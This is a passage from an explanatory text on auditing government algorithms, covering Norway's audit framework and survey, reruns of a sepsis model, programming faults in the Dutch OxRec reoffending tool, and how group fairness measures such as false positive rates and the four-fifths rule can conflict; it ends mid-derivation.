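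The auditor also asks whether the agency has a legal basis for using personal data and whether it uses more than it needs. Beckstrom's rule of thumb is to use only strictly essential data. This protects privacy, but an agency that follows it may not have the data on age or ethnic origin it needs to test for discrimination.

Good records of model development allow an auditor to rebuild the model. Beckstrom's list includes well-organised, commented code and details of the hardware and software. If the auditor runs the same code on the same data and gets a different result, the records may not describe the model the agency is using.

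The auditor also asks about hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the maximum number of successive tests in a decision tree. Developers who tried 200 combinations and kept the best should be able to show how they defined "best" and which data they used to judge it. Comparing the chosen model with simpler ones shows whether its complexity is necessary. In Norway, it was unclear from the documentation which choices the developers had made or why they had preferred one model to another.

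An agency should decide how good a model has to be before it sees the test results. Otherwise it may be tempted to accept whatever the model achieved. The Norwegian projects had specific goals for their benefits, but Riksrevisjonen found that they had not set targets for model quality and performance. Such targets would have shown when a model was ready for use. The agencies analysed results after launch and judged that the systems had achieved their main purpose, but only the tax administration had evaluated its system systematically.

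Change control matters because a retrained model or a new threshold can alter who gets selected while the screen looks the same to staff. This area also covers access rights and logs. If three administrators share one account and the threshold moves from 0.30 to 0.25 overnight, the log will show the change but not who made it. The Norwegian framework therefore includes a question about how far administrators use accounts that do not belong to a named person.

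Riksrevisjonen considers testing and maintenance riskier for AI than for traditional software, because a model's performance can change over time even if nobody changes the model. For example, if a new tax law doubled the limit on a deduction, many claims that used to be suspiciously large would become normal, but a model trained on older returns would keep flagging them. The auditor therefore asks whether the agency monitors the model regularly and updates it when the law changes.

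### Fairness and explanation

Six of the 54 entries in the Norwegian version concern equal treatment. The auditor asks whether the agency considered fairness throughout the project, whether the source data are biased, and whether they represent the people the system will be used on. Other entries cover safeguards in the choice of model and, for purchased systems, the supplier's documentation of its data. The last question is "Is there discrimination due to the data and model used?"

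Riksrevisjonen uses group fairness, which compares how the system treats groups that are alike in all relevant respects. An auditor might compare how many women and how many men the tax model wrongly selects for a check. A system with no field for sex or ethnic origin may still contain proxy variables for them, so Riksrevisjonen does not accept the lack of such a field as proof that the system is fair.

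The duty of equal treatment is also wider in Norwegian public administration than in the anti-discrimination act. Public bodies must not treat people or businesses differently without justification, even if no protected characteristic is involved. If the Labour Inspection Authority's model selected restaurants in one town for inspection more often than equally risky restaurants in another, the auditor would ask for a reason, even though the restaurants differ only in location.

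Beckstrom warns that a carelessly developed model can amplify a slight bias in its data. This happens easily when a system ranks people. Suppose two regions are the same size, and past checks found errors in 12% of returns from the first and 10% from the second. If the model's only input is region, it will score every return from the first region higher than every return from the second. An office with time to check a tenth of all returns would then check only returns from the first region, even though the error rates differ by only two percentage points.

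On transparency, Riksrevisjonen distinguishes openness, which means giving people relevant information, from explainability, which means understanding how the facts of a case lead to a particular result. Openness can depend on explainability. For example, Norway's Public Administration Act requires agencies to give reasons for individual decisions, including the rules and facts behind them. If an agency based a decision on a model's output but could not explain what produced that output, its reasons would be incomplete.

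One question in the catalogue is whether the agency tried to balance explainability against performance, so an agency can choose a complex model that is hard to explain if the gain in accuracy justifies it. Beckstrom stresses that the agency then needs to explain its choice of algorithm particularly clearly.

### What auditors need to know

The National Audit Office says auditors need to understand the main principles of machine learning, know the common programming languages and ways of implementing models, and be able to use suitable software tools. They also need a basic understanding of cloud services, because machine learning takes a lot of computing power, which agencies often rent.

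According to the white paper's overview, readers need some knowledge of quantitative methods but not expert knowledge of machine-learning models. Beckstrom goes further and says that an audit does not necessarily require highly specialised technical knowledge, provided that the agency has ample documentation and staff who understand the model.

The two positions are compatible if different members of a team answer different questions. A generalist can establish who owns a system or whether anyone approved its launch, while rebuilding the model takes a programmer. But Beckstrom's condition is demanding, since the agencies with the worst documentation are probably the ones where auditors most need to look inside the model. A team without a programmer would then have to report that it could not tell how the system behaves, or accept the agency's account.

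### Norway's survey

Norway's auditors first contacted around 200 government agencies and state-owned companies. Fewer than half had developed or used AI. The auditors then sent a questionnaire to 143 contacts at those that had, and 78% replied, describing nearly 200 systems. The auditors used a broad definition of AI that included simple software robots, and more than half of the systems used only simple models.

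The respondents' written guidelines covered privacy more often than bias. Among organisational units with at least one system that used personal data, 64% had guidelines on building privacy into a system and 42% on testing its results for bias. About 60% of all units reported work on robustness, such as continuous testing to keep systems stable, but only 25% to 30% made information about their use of AI, or about how the systems reached their results, openly available to the people affected.

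In the survey, the auditors also asked whether anyone had tested for bias between groups of people. They asked this only about systems that could affect individuals directly and substantially, which made up 16% of the nearly 200 systems surveyed, or about 31. Respondents had tested 13% of these systems (about four) and had not tested 58% (about 18). For the remaining 29% (about nine), they did not know.

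Some of the reasons for not testing were better than others. A few respondents said that their system was a simple robot or affected only businesses. Others said that their system was at an early stage of development, that they had too little data, or that they were not allowed to use the personal data a test would require. The last two are real obstacles that an agency cannot always remove by itself. Another reason was that staff checked the results and always corrected them. Corrections help the people concerned, but they reveal bias only if staff record and compare them, which would itself be a simple test.

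### How the auditors scored the four systems

For the case studies, Riksrevisjonen rated each question low, medium or high, worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The score for each principle, such as privacy or equal treatment, is the percentage of the possible points that a system earned:

score = (number of highs + 0.5 × number of mediums) / number of questions × 100%

Suppose two agencies have each built a system. The question about the supplier's documentation does not apply, which leaves five questions on equal treatment.

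| Question | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Did it consider fairness throughout the project? | 0.5 | 1 |
| Did it check the source data for bias? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Do the data represent the people affected? | 0.5 | 1 |
| Did it guard against bias in its modelling choices? | 0.5 | 0 |
| Did it examine whether the finished system discriminates? | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score | 2.5 / 5 = 50% | 2.5 / 5 = 50% |

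Agency A has done some work on everything. Agency B has planned carefully and collected good data but has never examined the finished system. Both agencies have the same score. Agency B could raise its score to 70% by testing the system thoroughly or by writing a thorough account of how it avoided bias in its modelling choices. Either would add one point, but only the test would show how the system treats people.

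The number of questions also affects the scores. Equal treatment has five questions, so raising one answer by one level adds ten percentage points. Robustness and security has thirteen questions for a system built in-house, so the same improvement would add about four. Scores for equal treatment will therefore tend to vary more, even if agencies are equally inconsistent in both areas.

It is also unclear how to rate an agency that tests its system and finds discrimination. The agency has done more than one that never tested, but a high rating on a question about discrimination could suggest that the system doesn't discriminate. Riksrevisjonen calls the rating an "activity level", which implies that the agency should get credit for testing. The office chose this term because not every requirement is equally relevant to every system, so a low or medium rating may sometimes be sufficient.

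The three systems built in-house scored high on governance, privacy, and robustness and security. They scored lower on transparency and equal treatment, where the results also varied more. Governance had some serious gaps despite its high score. The agencies had assessed the risks of AI in general terms but not for each system, performance targets were missing, and documentation was weak.

The published chart of scores covers three of the four systems. It leaves out the hospital's microscope, the only one that the auditors classified as high-risk under the EU's proposed AI Act. Because the microscope was certified, Riksrevisjonen considered some of the criteria the responsibility of the body that had assessed it, not of the hospital. The audit did not examine whether the certification requirements covered the particular risks of AI. The auditors still described how the hospital had adapted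 and validated the microscope, and found much the same pattern as in the other three cases.

### What the audit revealed and what it left unmeasured

Most importantly, the National Audit Office of Norway found that nobody had analysed whether any of the four systems worked equally well for different groups of people. The project teams had considered equal treatment in general terms and carried out few tests for bias. They assumed that a system treats people equally if it applies the same calculation to everyone, and that a human decision-maker provides a further safeguard.

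A model can apply the same calculation to everyone and still treat groups unequally. The tax model, for example, could wrongly flag 3% of office workers and 12% of fishermen because it learned what a normal return looks like mostly from office workers' returns.

The second assumption is stronger, but how much protection a person provides depends on the stage at which they are involved. In the tax system, caseworkers decide whether to check the people the model has selected. They can drop a pointless check, but the model gives them no reason to look at the returns it did not select.

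In the pension system, the caseworker sets the amount first and then compares it with the model's estimate. This is better because a poor estimate does not determine the pension. But two caseworkers used to work on every case, and the model replaced one of them. If its estimates were less accurate for widowers than for widows, a mistake in a widower's pension would be more likely to go unnoticed. The auditors concluded that systems that only support human decisions also carry a risk of discrimination.

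Riksrevisjonen relied on documents and information from the project teams and did not review code or run technical tests, so its findings do not show that any of the four systems treats people unfairly. It states that a low score for equal treatment means that a project documented few activities to ensure it, not that the system treats people differently.

The audit revealed a gap that the agencies' own reports of success would not have shown. It found the same gap in systems as different as a microscope and a tax model, which suggests that the cause was not one careless team. The finding is hard to dispute, because a project team that has compared results between groups can produce the comparison. The auditors could reach the finding without source code, which made it feasible to combine the case studies with a survey of the whole central government.

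Testing one system would have made the audit more informative, though there were reasons not to go further. Parliament needed to know how well the government was using AI, testing every system would have taken much more time, and the auditors regarded the in-house systems as small, low-risk projects. But the tax administration knew which taxpayers its model had selected and what the checks had found. If it also held their ages, the auditors could have asked for the share of unnecessary checks in each age group. These figures would have let the auditors measure something they had assumed, although they would not have settled whether the model was fair, partly because they leave out everyone the model did not select.

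The auditors criticised the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, which coordinates digital policy, and gave no verdict on any of the four systems. They called the ministry's efforts to help agencies use AI, and use it responsibly, "unsatisfactory", the mildest of their three levels of criticism. Among other things, they recommended that the ministry provide guidance on how to apply the ethical principles in practice. Norway had no harmonised method for detecting bias in algorithms, and it was unclear which personal data an agency would need to do this. An agency with a low score for equal treatment could therefore see that it had more work to do, but it could not learn from the available guidance which test to run.

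## What does an auditor do when testing a model?

An auditor who tests a model runs it, rather than relying only on documents and interviews as Norway's auditors did. She usually still starts with documents and interviews, because they take less work and show which tests are worth running.

Schwarz (2025), in *Auditing Framework of ML Models Applied in Medicine*, followed the sequence in the five audit offices' white paper by reviewing the documentation, inspecting the data and code, and then repeating the training and recalculating the reported performance. His doctoral thesis at LMU Munich condenses 41 publications into a core catalogue of 30 questions. He tried the catalogue on a published research model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive-care patients.

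Another audit, by the Dutch justice inspectorate in 2025, examined OxRec, a tool developed at Oxford University that estimates a person's chance of reoffending within one or two years. Dutch probation staff have used it since 2018 and rely on it daily when advising prosecutors and courts about suspects and offenders. The main finding of the inspectorate's report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, February 2026), is that the probation service had never applied the tool correctly.

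### Documents and interviews

For this step the auditor needs the design documents, test reports and user instructions, and time with the people who own, built and use the system. She asks several of them the same questions separately and compares their answers with the documents. A failure might be a missing test report or a rule that staff have never heard of.

Even reading documents takes judgement. Schwarz and a colleague independently rated whether the sepsis project had addressed each of the 30 questions fully, partly or not at all. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.51, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Schwarz had accepted informal evidence, while his colleague looked for the exact procedures the catalogue gives as examples. A team can avoid some of these differences by deciding beforehand what counts as evidence.

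Schwarz found nine questions unaddressed, including whether anyone could switch the model off and return to the old procedure. That gap would be serious in a hospital, but less so in a research project whose model no hospital had installed.

At the probation service, the inspectors found that daily practice differed from the official instructions. According to the training material, OxRec only supports staff's own judgement. But a training podcast compared that judgement to tossing a coin, and the software displays OxRec's result just before staff enter their final assessment. The inspectors interviewed only five probation workers and heard that the tool counted as much as their own estimate and sometimes settled doubtful cases. In 2023 and 2024, the final assessment matched OxRec's result in 78% of cases.

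Staff might have reached the same conclusions without the tool, so the 78% does not show how far it influenced them. An experiment could show this. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik et al., 2024) reports a pilot of its audit procedure on a system that recommends settings for a safety-critical component to engineers, ranked from best to worst. The supplier did not log which settings the engineers chose. The paper recommends logging these choices and sometimes shuffling the list. If engineers still picked the top setting when a better one was further down, they would be trusting the ranking more than their own expertise.

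### Tracing data to its source

To check the training data against its sources, the auditor needs the list of data sources, the definition of every field and the scripts that extracted the records. She picks some training records and traces each one back to the original file. Then she picks some original files and checks that they reached the training data, because tracing back from the training data can't reveal records that were lost along the way. The test fails if a value changed, a record disappeared, or a field means something different from what the developers assumed.

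The Dutch probation service used OxRec with definitions that differed from the developers' for eleven of the thirteen features. For example, the developers had counted people as employed if they had paid work for at least four hours a month, while the probation service also counted volunteering and looking after children. The model was therefore applying weights learned under one set of definitions to data recorded under another.

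The developers derived the weights from 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, but the Dutch service also uses the tool for suspects and for offenders who were never in prison. Before the launch, the developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch cases from 2011 and 2012. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The tool's AUC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands.

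The developers then lowered all the scores to match the Dutch rate of reoffending, but kept the Swedish weights. In reply to questions for NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), Seena Fazel, one of the developers, rejected the criticism that the tool relies on old Swedish data, because they had revised it for Dutch use. The revision corrected the average score but could not correct the weight of any feature that matters more in one country than in the other.

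The Dutch version lacked two of the original features. One was severe mental illness, such as psychosis, for which the developers had no Dutch data. The software treats everyone as if they do not have it, so it underestimates the risk for people who do. Fazel replied that this applies to no more than 3% of people in comparable samples. Such a small share limits the effect on the average without reducing the error for those people.

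Sometimes the material an auditor needs is unavailable. When Benbouzid and colleagues audited the engineers' system, it was almost ready for sale, and some of the data and models from its development were no longer accessible. Their other pilot concerned the camera system of GARMI, a robot that helps older people with rehabilitation exercises and stops if it detects pain in the person's face. That project was at such an early stage that its team had not yet produced enough records about the data and models to audit. Benbouzid and colleagues therefore advise checking whether a system is auditable before planning the audit, and starting early enough to tell developers which records to keep. They also marked on a diagram which stages of each system they had examined, so that readers could see how much the audit covered.

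### Checking for overlap between training and test records

A good result on a held-out test set means little if some of the test records were also in the training data. This is a form of data leakage, in which a model learns from information it will not have in real use. To check for it, the auditor needs the identifiers of the records in both sets. She looks first for identifiers that occur in both, then for the same person under different case numbers, and then for records that are identical apart from the identifier.

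Suppose a benefits office tests two fraud models on 1,000 old claims. The numbers here are invented. A mistake in merging two files put 300 of those claims in the training data too. The complex model has practically memorised those 300, while the simple one has learned only general patterns.

| | Complex model | Simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 300 repeated claims | 297 (99%) | 252 (84%) |
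| Correct on the 700 new claims | 560 (80%) | 581 (83%) |
| Accuracy reported for all 1,000 | 85.7% | 83.3% |

The office requires an accuracy of 85%, so it approves the complex model. On claims the model has not seen, its accuracy is only 80%. With 700 claims, the margin of error is about three points either way, so chance does not explain the shortfall. The overlap also makes the office choose the wrong model, because it inflates measured accuracy most for the model that memorises most.

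The auditor would remove the 300 repeated claims and calculate the accuracy again. If the developers had also used the test results to choose settings, she would need new claims to test the model on, because the other 700 would no longer be an independent test.

Overlap can easily occur when each person has many records. The sepsis model makes a prediction for every hour of a patient's stay, and a patient's measurements at three o'clock look much like those at four. The developers assigned each whole stay to one set or the other. If they had divided the hours at random, almost every patient would have been in both sets. They also published files listing the stays in each set, which an auditor can compare in minutes. She would also have to check for patients who were admitted more than once, because each admission has its own number.

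### Rerunning the code

For a full rerun, the auditor needs the code, the data, the versions of all the software and a powerful enough computer. She trains the model again and compares its performance with the reported figures. Before starting, she should decide how large a difference she will accept, since small differences are normal.

The sepsis project was a good candidate because its developers had published all their code and used four intensive-care databases that accredited researchers can access. Schwarz still found the work much harder than expected. The instructions did not specify which version of a data-preparation package to use, and the current one produced an error. He learned the right version in an informal conversation. File and column names did not match, and his newer hardware required newer software, so he had to rewrite parts of the code.

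The table shows his results for the best model, a deep neural network. "Same database" means the training and test patients came from the same source, and "other databases" means they came from different sources. The developers set the alarm threshold so that the model would catch 80% of sepsis cases.

| Measure | Reported | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, same database | 0.846 | 0.797 |
| AUC, other databases | 0.761 | 0.717 |
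| Share of alarms that were correct, same database | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Share of alarms that were correct, other databases | 31.8% | 28.3% |
| Median warning time, same database | 3.7 hours | No meaningful result |

Schwarz concluded that he had reproduced the magnitude of the AUC and of the share of correct alarms, and the deep network again performed best. His conclusion is fair, but his results were consistently worse than the published ones. For the other databases, the reported AUC of 0.761 lies above the 95% confidence interval of his own, which ran from 0.693 to 0.740. Schwarz suspected that the gap arose because he had skipped the developers' final tuning steps. If so, it doesn't indicate an error in the published figures, but only a rerun with the tuning could confirm his explanation.

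The warning time was a clearer failure, coming out as zero for every model and database. Schwarz compared one patient's record with a file from the developers. Their file marked the patient's first six hours as free of sepsis, while the published code had marked every hour as sepsis. He suspected an error in the published code but did not find the line responsible. The warning time may be the most important figure for doctors, because an alarm is of little use once the patient is visibly ill.

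He also could not retrain the simplest model, a logistic regression, on three of the four databases, even with runs of almost two weeks. An auditor would have to report this as a test she could not complete, rather than one the model failed.

### Comparing the software with its specification

Besides rerunning the developers' code, the auditor needs to compare the live software with the specification, because the organisation may use a different model in its daily work. This comparison exposed the errors at the probation service.

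OxRec is simple enough to check by hand. Each answer about a person adds a fixed weight to a score or subtracts one from it, and a formula turns the total into a percentage. The developers had published the weights and formulas. When the inspectors read the service's source code and functional design, they found three faults:

- Programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, so the estimates were too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else.
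- The software treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners.
- For general reoffending, the weight for drug misuse was 0.512 instead of 0.571. In this type of model, that means drug misuse multiplied the rate of reoffending by about 1.67 instead of 1.77.

From the version history, the inspectors established that all three faults had been there since the launch in 2018.

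The first two faults cancelled each other out for people who had spent less than six months in prison. The software wrongly classed them as non-prisoners and then, because of the swap, used the prisoners' formula, which was the right one. A tester who tried only a person with a three-month sentence would have missed the swap. If programmers had fixed the swap but not the classification, the estimates for this group would have become wrong. An auditor therefore tests several kinds of cases and repeats the tests after every repair.

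To measure the effect, the inspectors calculated the risk for all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers, first with the published model and then with the service's version. For general reoffending, the risk category (low, medium or high) was wrong for 21% of combinations (too low for 14% and too high for 7%). For violent reoffending, it was wrong for 6%. These figures reflect both the two missing features and the programming errors.

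The 21% is a share of combinations, not of people, because the inspectors counted every combination once, even if it describes hardly anyone. Fazel considers the effect overstated, and told NL Times that the average difference in predicted risk was about 1% in his own simulation of 100,000 individuals. But an average can be low even when individual errors are large, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the inspectors' simulation, three quarters of the estimates for general reoffending were too low, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and the rest were too high, by an average of 6.2. Overall, the estimates were only about two points too low on average, but the average size of the error was about five points.

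Neither simulation used the answers about real people. The service has collected data since 2018, so someone could run the stored answers through the correct formula and count how many categories change. That would give a better estimate than either simulation.

### Comparing the model with a simpler one

The auditor trains a simpler model on the same data, or takes the rule that staff used before, and tests it on the same cases as the complex model. The complex model fails if it performs no better.

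In the sepsis project, a model made of many small decision trees had an AUC only 1.5% lower than the deep network's on patients from the same database. On patients from other databases, its AUC was 8% lower and its median warning time was about half as long, by Schwarz's estimate from the developers' charts. The deep network therefore seems to have an advantage when used at a new hospital.

But on one of the four databases, the deep network performed worse than SOFA, a score that doctors already use to rate how well six organ systems are working. SOFA's AUC was 4.4% higher. A hospital with similar patients would want to know that before buying the network. All these comparisons use the developers' figures, including the warning times that Schwarz could not reproduce.

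An auditor can also simplify a model by removing a feature. The probation service says a person's neighbourhood score changes OxRec's estimate by 0 to 2% on average. If so, the tool would probably do almost as well without the score, but the inspectors found that nobody had compared the two versions.

### Altered and faulty inputs

For this test, the auditor needs a copy of the system that she can use without affecting real cases. She submits records with missing or impossible values, and real records with small changes. The system should reject a birth year of 2091, for example. A crash is inconvenient, but a normal-looking score is worse because nobody will notice the mistake. The system also fails if a small change makes the score jump by a large amount for no good reason.

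The auditor also needs to know what level of performance is acceptable. The engineers' system has to work in different temperatures and on slopes, so Benbouzid and colleagues recommended documenting how well it should perform in each situation and then testing it in the extreme ones.

Schwarz added random noise to the 59 vital signs and laboratory values in some of the sepsis data. The noise was typically as large as the normal variation in each value. The AUC went from 0.933 to 0.934 for patients from the database on which he had trained the model, and from 0.788 to 0.799 for patients from the other three databases. He concluded that the model was quite resilient.

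A less comforting possibility is that the model responds more to the staff's suspicion than to the patient's condition. Schwarz altered only 59 of the model's 190 inputs. The others include how often staff took each measurement and whether a value was missing, and nurses and doctors measure more often when they are worried about a patient. If so, the model would give little warning about a patient nobody is worried about. An auditor could check this by scrambling the measurement counts and leaving the vital signs alone. Schwarz's test was also small, with between 29 and 52 stays per database.

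### Access, logs and change records

Checking who can change a model and how changes are approved is ordinary IT auditing. The auditor asks for the list of accounts that can change the model or its data and compares it with the list of current staff. She then picks some changes from the log and asks for the request, test and approval records for each one. A failure might be an active account that belongs to someone who left last year, or a new threshold that nobody approved.

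The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) assessed nine algorithms against the Court's 2021 framework. The Court chose algorithms that were in use, looking for a large impact on citizens, a high risk of irresponsible use, and a mix of policy areas and algorithm types. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
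|---|---|---|
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Met all requirements |
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Decides whether someone is medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks whether benefit payments are regular | Met all requirements |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Failed on several points, including no check for bias |
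| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed on several points, including no agreement with the supplier on responsibilities |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several points, including no way to verify the results independently |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide which businesses get COVID-19 support | Inadequate IT controls |
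| Benefits department of the tax administration | Helps award housing benefit | Inadequate IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Inadequate IT controls |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. These must be the six that failed, since the other three met every requirement. Without that knowledge, an organisation cannot rule out that someone has altered the data.

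The driving algorithm passed and the migration one failed, even though deciding whether someone is fit to drive is harder and more sensitive than checking whether a name is already in a register. The results differed because of how the organisations managed the algorithms. A pass means only that an algorithm met basic requirements, since the Court did not test whether each decision was correct.

The Netherlands Court of Audit warns that switching off an algorithm has risks too, even when an auditor has found serious failures in it. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more work to do by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

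### Looking for decline after deployment

To test whether a model has got worse since its launch, the auditor needs its past predictions and the actual outcomes. She calculates its performance for each month or year and looks for a trend. She also checks whether the predicted percentages still match the outcomes. If the model gave 100 people a 20% chance of reoffending and only ten of them reoffended, it is now overestimating the risk, even if it still ranks people in the right order.

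The probation service had not done this since the launch. OxRec predicts reoffending within two years, so the service could have checked its first predictions in 2020. It used the tool more than 43,500 times a year, which would have given it more than enough data. A check might also have revealed the swapped formulas, because the estimates would have been too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else.

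The comparison is imperfect because the prediction can affect the outcome. If a high score leads to closer supervision and the person does not reoffend, the score looks wrong even though it may have been right. An auditor can reduce this problem by comparing people with similar scores and supervision, if the service recorded the supervision.

Benbouzid and colleagues suggest building such tests into the system. For example, after a set number of cases, the software could calculate a fairness measure for men and women and log the result only if it falls below 95%. The next auditor could then examine these records. She would first need to check that the test had been running, because an empty log could mean either that nothing went wrong or that someone switched the test off.

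### Questions about people's treatment

The results of these tests are clear when the auditor can compare them with something definite, such as a published weight, a reported accuracy or a list of current staff. It is much harder to establish how a system has affected the people it was used on.

In the probation case, the tests showed that the estimates were wrong, but not that anyone received a wrong sentence. The inspectors did not examine the effect on the advice, although they found 97 published court rulings that mention OxRec's estimates. According to the government's reply, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and suspended its use of OxRec on 12 February 2026 until it has made all the improvements. The state secretary wrote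 that it is impossible to establish afterwards whether staff would have given different advice, because nobody can reconstruct their judgement.

Correct software can also treat people unfairly. Even if programmers fixed every fault, OxRec would still use income and neighbourhood score, which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers likely proxy variables for race or nationality. The inspectors concluded that the service was prohibited from using them because it had not met the strict conditions for justifying their use. In a later answer to parliament, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2026) acknowledged that the two features might lead to indirect discrimination, but added that using them can be justified under those conditions. Rerunning the code cannot show whether the service meets them.

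It is also unclear which legal standards apply. The service argued that OxRec is not an AI system under the EU's AI Act because it does not keep learning, and the inspectors disagreed. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use the case to examine where traditional statistics ends and AI begins. An auditor can run the same tests whether or not OxRec counts as AI, but its classification affects which criteria she has to apply.

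The sepsis model's inputs include age and sex, and its data come only from Western Europe and the United States. The rerun could not show whether the model recognises sepsis as well in women as in men, because an overall AUC combines the groups. To find out, an auditor would have to calculate the results for each group and decide which differences matter.

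## How is unequal treatment measured, and why do the measures conflict?

Auditors usually measure unequal treatment by calculating the same statistic for two groups and comparing the results. They can choose from many statistics, and a model can look fair on one and unfair on another. When the actual outcome is more common in one group than in the other, almost no model can look fair on all of them.

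Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate, shows how this happens. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the model and had the city run tests on the real records.

### The counts behind the measures

Suppose a model has flagged some applications and investigators have established which ones really needed investigation. Every application then belongs to one of four categories:

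- true positive (TP): the model flagged it, and it needed investigation
- false positive (FP): the model flagged it, but it was in order
- true negative (TN): the model passed it, and it was in order
- false negative (FN): the model passed it, but it needed investigation

The table of these counts is called a confusion matrix, and auditors calculate most group fairness measures from it. The percentages below are for the first version of Smart Check. The false negative rates can be calculated from Lighthouse's other figures.

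| Measure | Formula | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of all applicants flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate: share flagged among applicants in order | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False negative rate: share missed among those needing investigation | FN / (FN + TP) | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| Precision: share of flags that were right | TP / (TP + FP) | 60.4% | 66.7% |
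| False positive share: wrong flags as a share of all applicants | FP / everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants much worse as measured by the false positive rate. It flagged 44% of those whose application was in order, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. Precision was worse for Dutch applicants, because 39.6% of the flags on them were wrong, compared with 33.3% for non-Dutch applicants. Both measures concern wrong flags, but the false positive rate divides them by everyone whose application was in order, while precision concerns only the people the model flagged.

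Many models produce a score before anyone sets a threshold, and auditors can test the scores too. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 70% of the people who score 0.7 turn out to have it. To test for fairness, auditors check calibration separately in each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if a score of 0.7 means a 70% risk for men and a 50% risk for women, users have a reason to treat men and women with the same score differently.

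Calibrated scores don't guarantee equal precision. Suppose a system flags everyone who scores above 0.5, and the flagged men all score 0.9 while the flagged women all score 0.6. The scores could be perfectly calibrated, but the flags would be right for 90% of those men and only 60% of those women.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

An auditor can compare two selection rates by subtracting one from the other or by dividing one by the other. For Smart Check, the difference was 18.5 percentage points, and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher was 0.65.

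The best-known limit on the ratio is the four-fifths rule, from American employment guidelines of 1978. According to the EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work, enforcement agencies will generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. For example, an employer that invites 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants to an interview has a ratio of 0.7, which is below the limit of 0.8.

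The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. An employer can also justify an adverse impact by showing that the selection procedure is valid for the job.

The rule was written for hiring, where people want to be selected, and it works less well for fraud checks. Suppose a tax office checks 3% of one group and 1% of another. The ratio of those rates is 0.33, which suggests a large disparity. But the office leaves 97% of the first group and 99% of the second unchecked, and the ratio of those rates is 0.98. Both ratios describe the same decisions, so an auditor who reports one should also give the underlying rates.

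The rule's legal standing is also changing. In June 2026, the US Justice Department concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to engage in racial discrimination. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its regulations. The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines, and according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that withdrawal would not change the statute requiring employers to justify hiring practices with unequal effects. Employers would lose the official method for proving that a practice is justified but could still be sued.

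### Comparing individuals, and why deleting a field is not enough

Group statistics can hide unfair treatment of a particular person. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's audit office, describes two alternatives but used group fairness in its own audit.

Individual fairness means that a model gives similar people similar results. To test for it, the auditor has to define "similar", for example by deciding whether two applicants with the same income are alike if one has moved house five times. If frequent moves are a proxy for migration background, that decision may determine whether the model passes. Riksrevisjonen notes that auditors use individual fairness less often because similarity is hard to measure.

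Counterfactual fairness means that a person would have got the same result with a different protected characteristic. The simplest test is to take a woman's record, change the field for sex to "male", and run the model again. If the score changes, the model is using the field. But other facts in the record may also depend on sex. A woman who trained as a nurse might have trained as an electrician if she had been a man. Changing only the field for sex misses any effect of her training, but to change her training too, the auditor has to guess what it would have been.

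Developers often take the simpler approach of deleting protected characteristics from the input and considering the model fair, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness". This was not enough for Smart Check. Its 15 features did not include gender, nationality or age, and its developers also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The first version still wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The remaining features can act as proxies, and frequent moves might be one. A test that changed the nationality field would not have detected this disparity, because the model had no such field.

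Deleting the field can even make a model less fair. Suppose that a short employment history is a warning sign for someone who grew up in the country, but for a recent migrant it shows only when they arrived. A model with data on recent migration could learn to ignore the migrant's short history. Without that data, it has to give both people the same points for a short history, and the migrant's score will be too high. An organisation might have good legal reasons not to use the field, but it can't assume that leaving it out protects migrants. It also needs the data to test the model, and often doesn't have it.

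### Deriving the conflict

The conflict between the group measures follows from arithmetic. In a group of *N* people with a base rate of *p*, *pN* people have the outcome. The model correctly identifies a share of them, called the true positive rate (TPR), which is 1 minus the false negative rate. This gives TPR × *pN* true positives.

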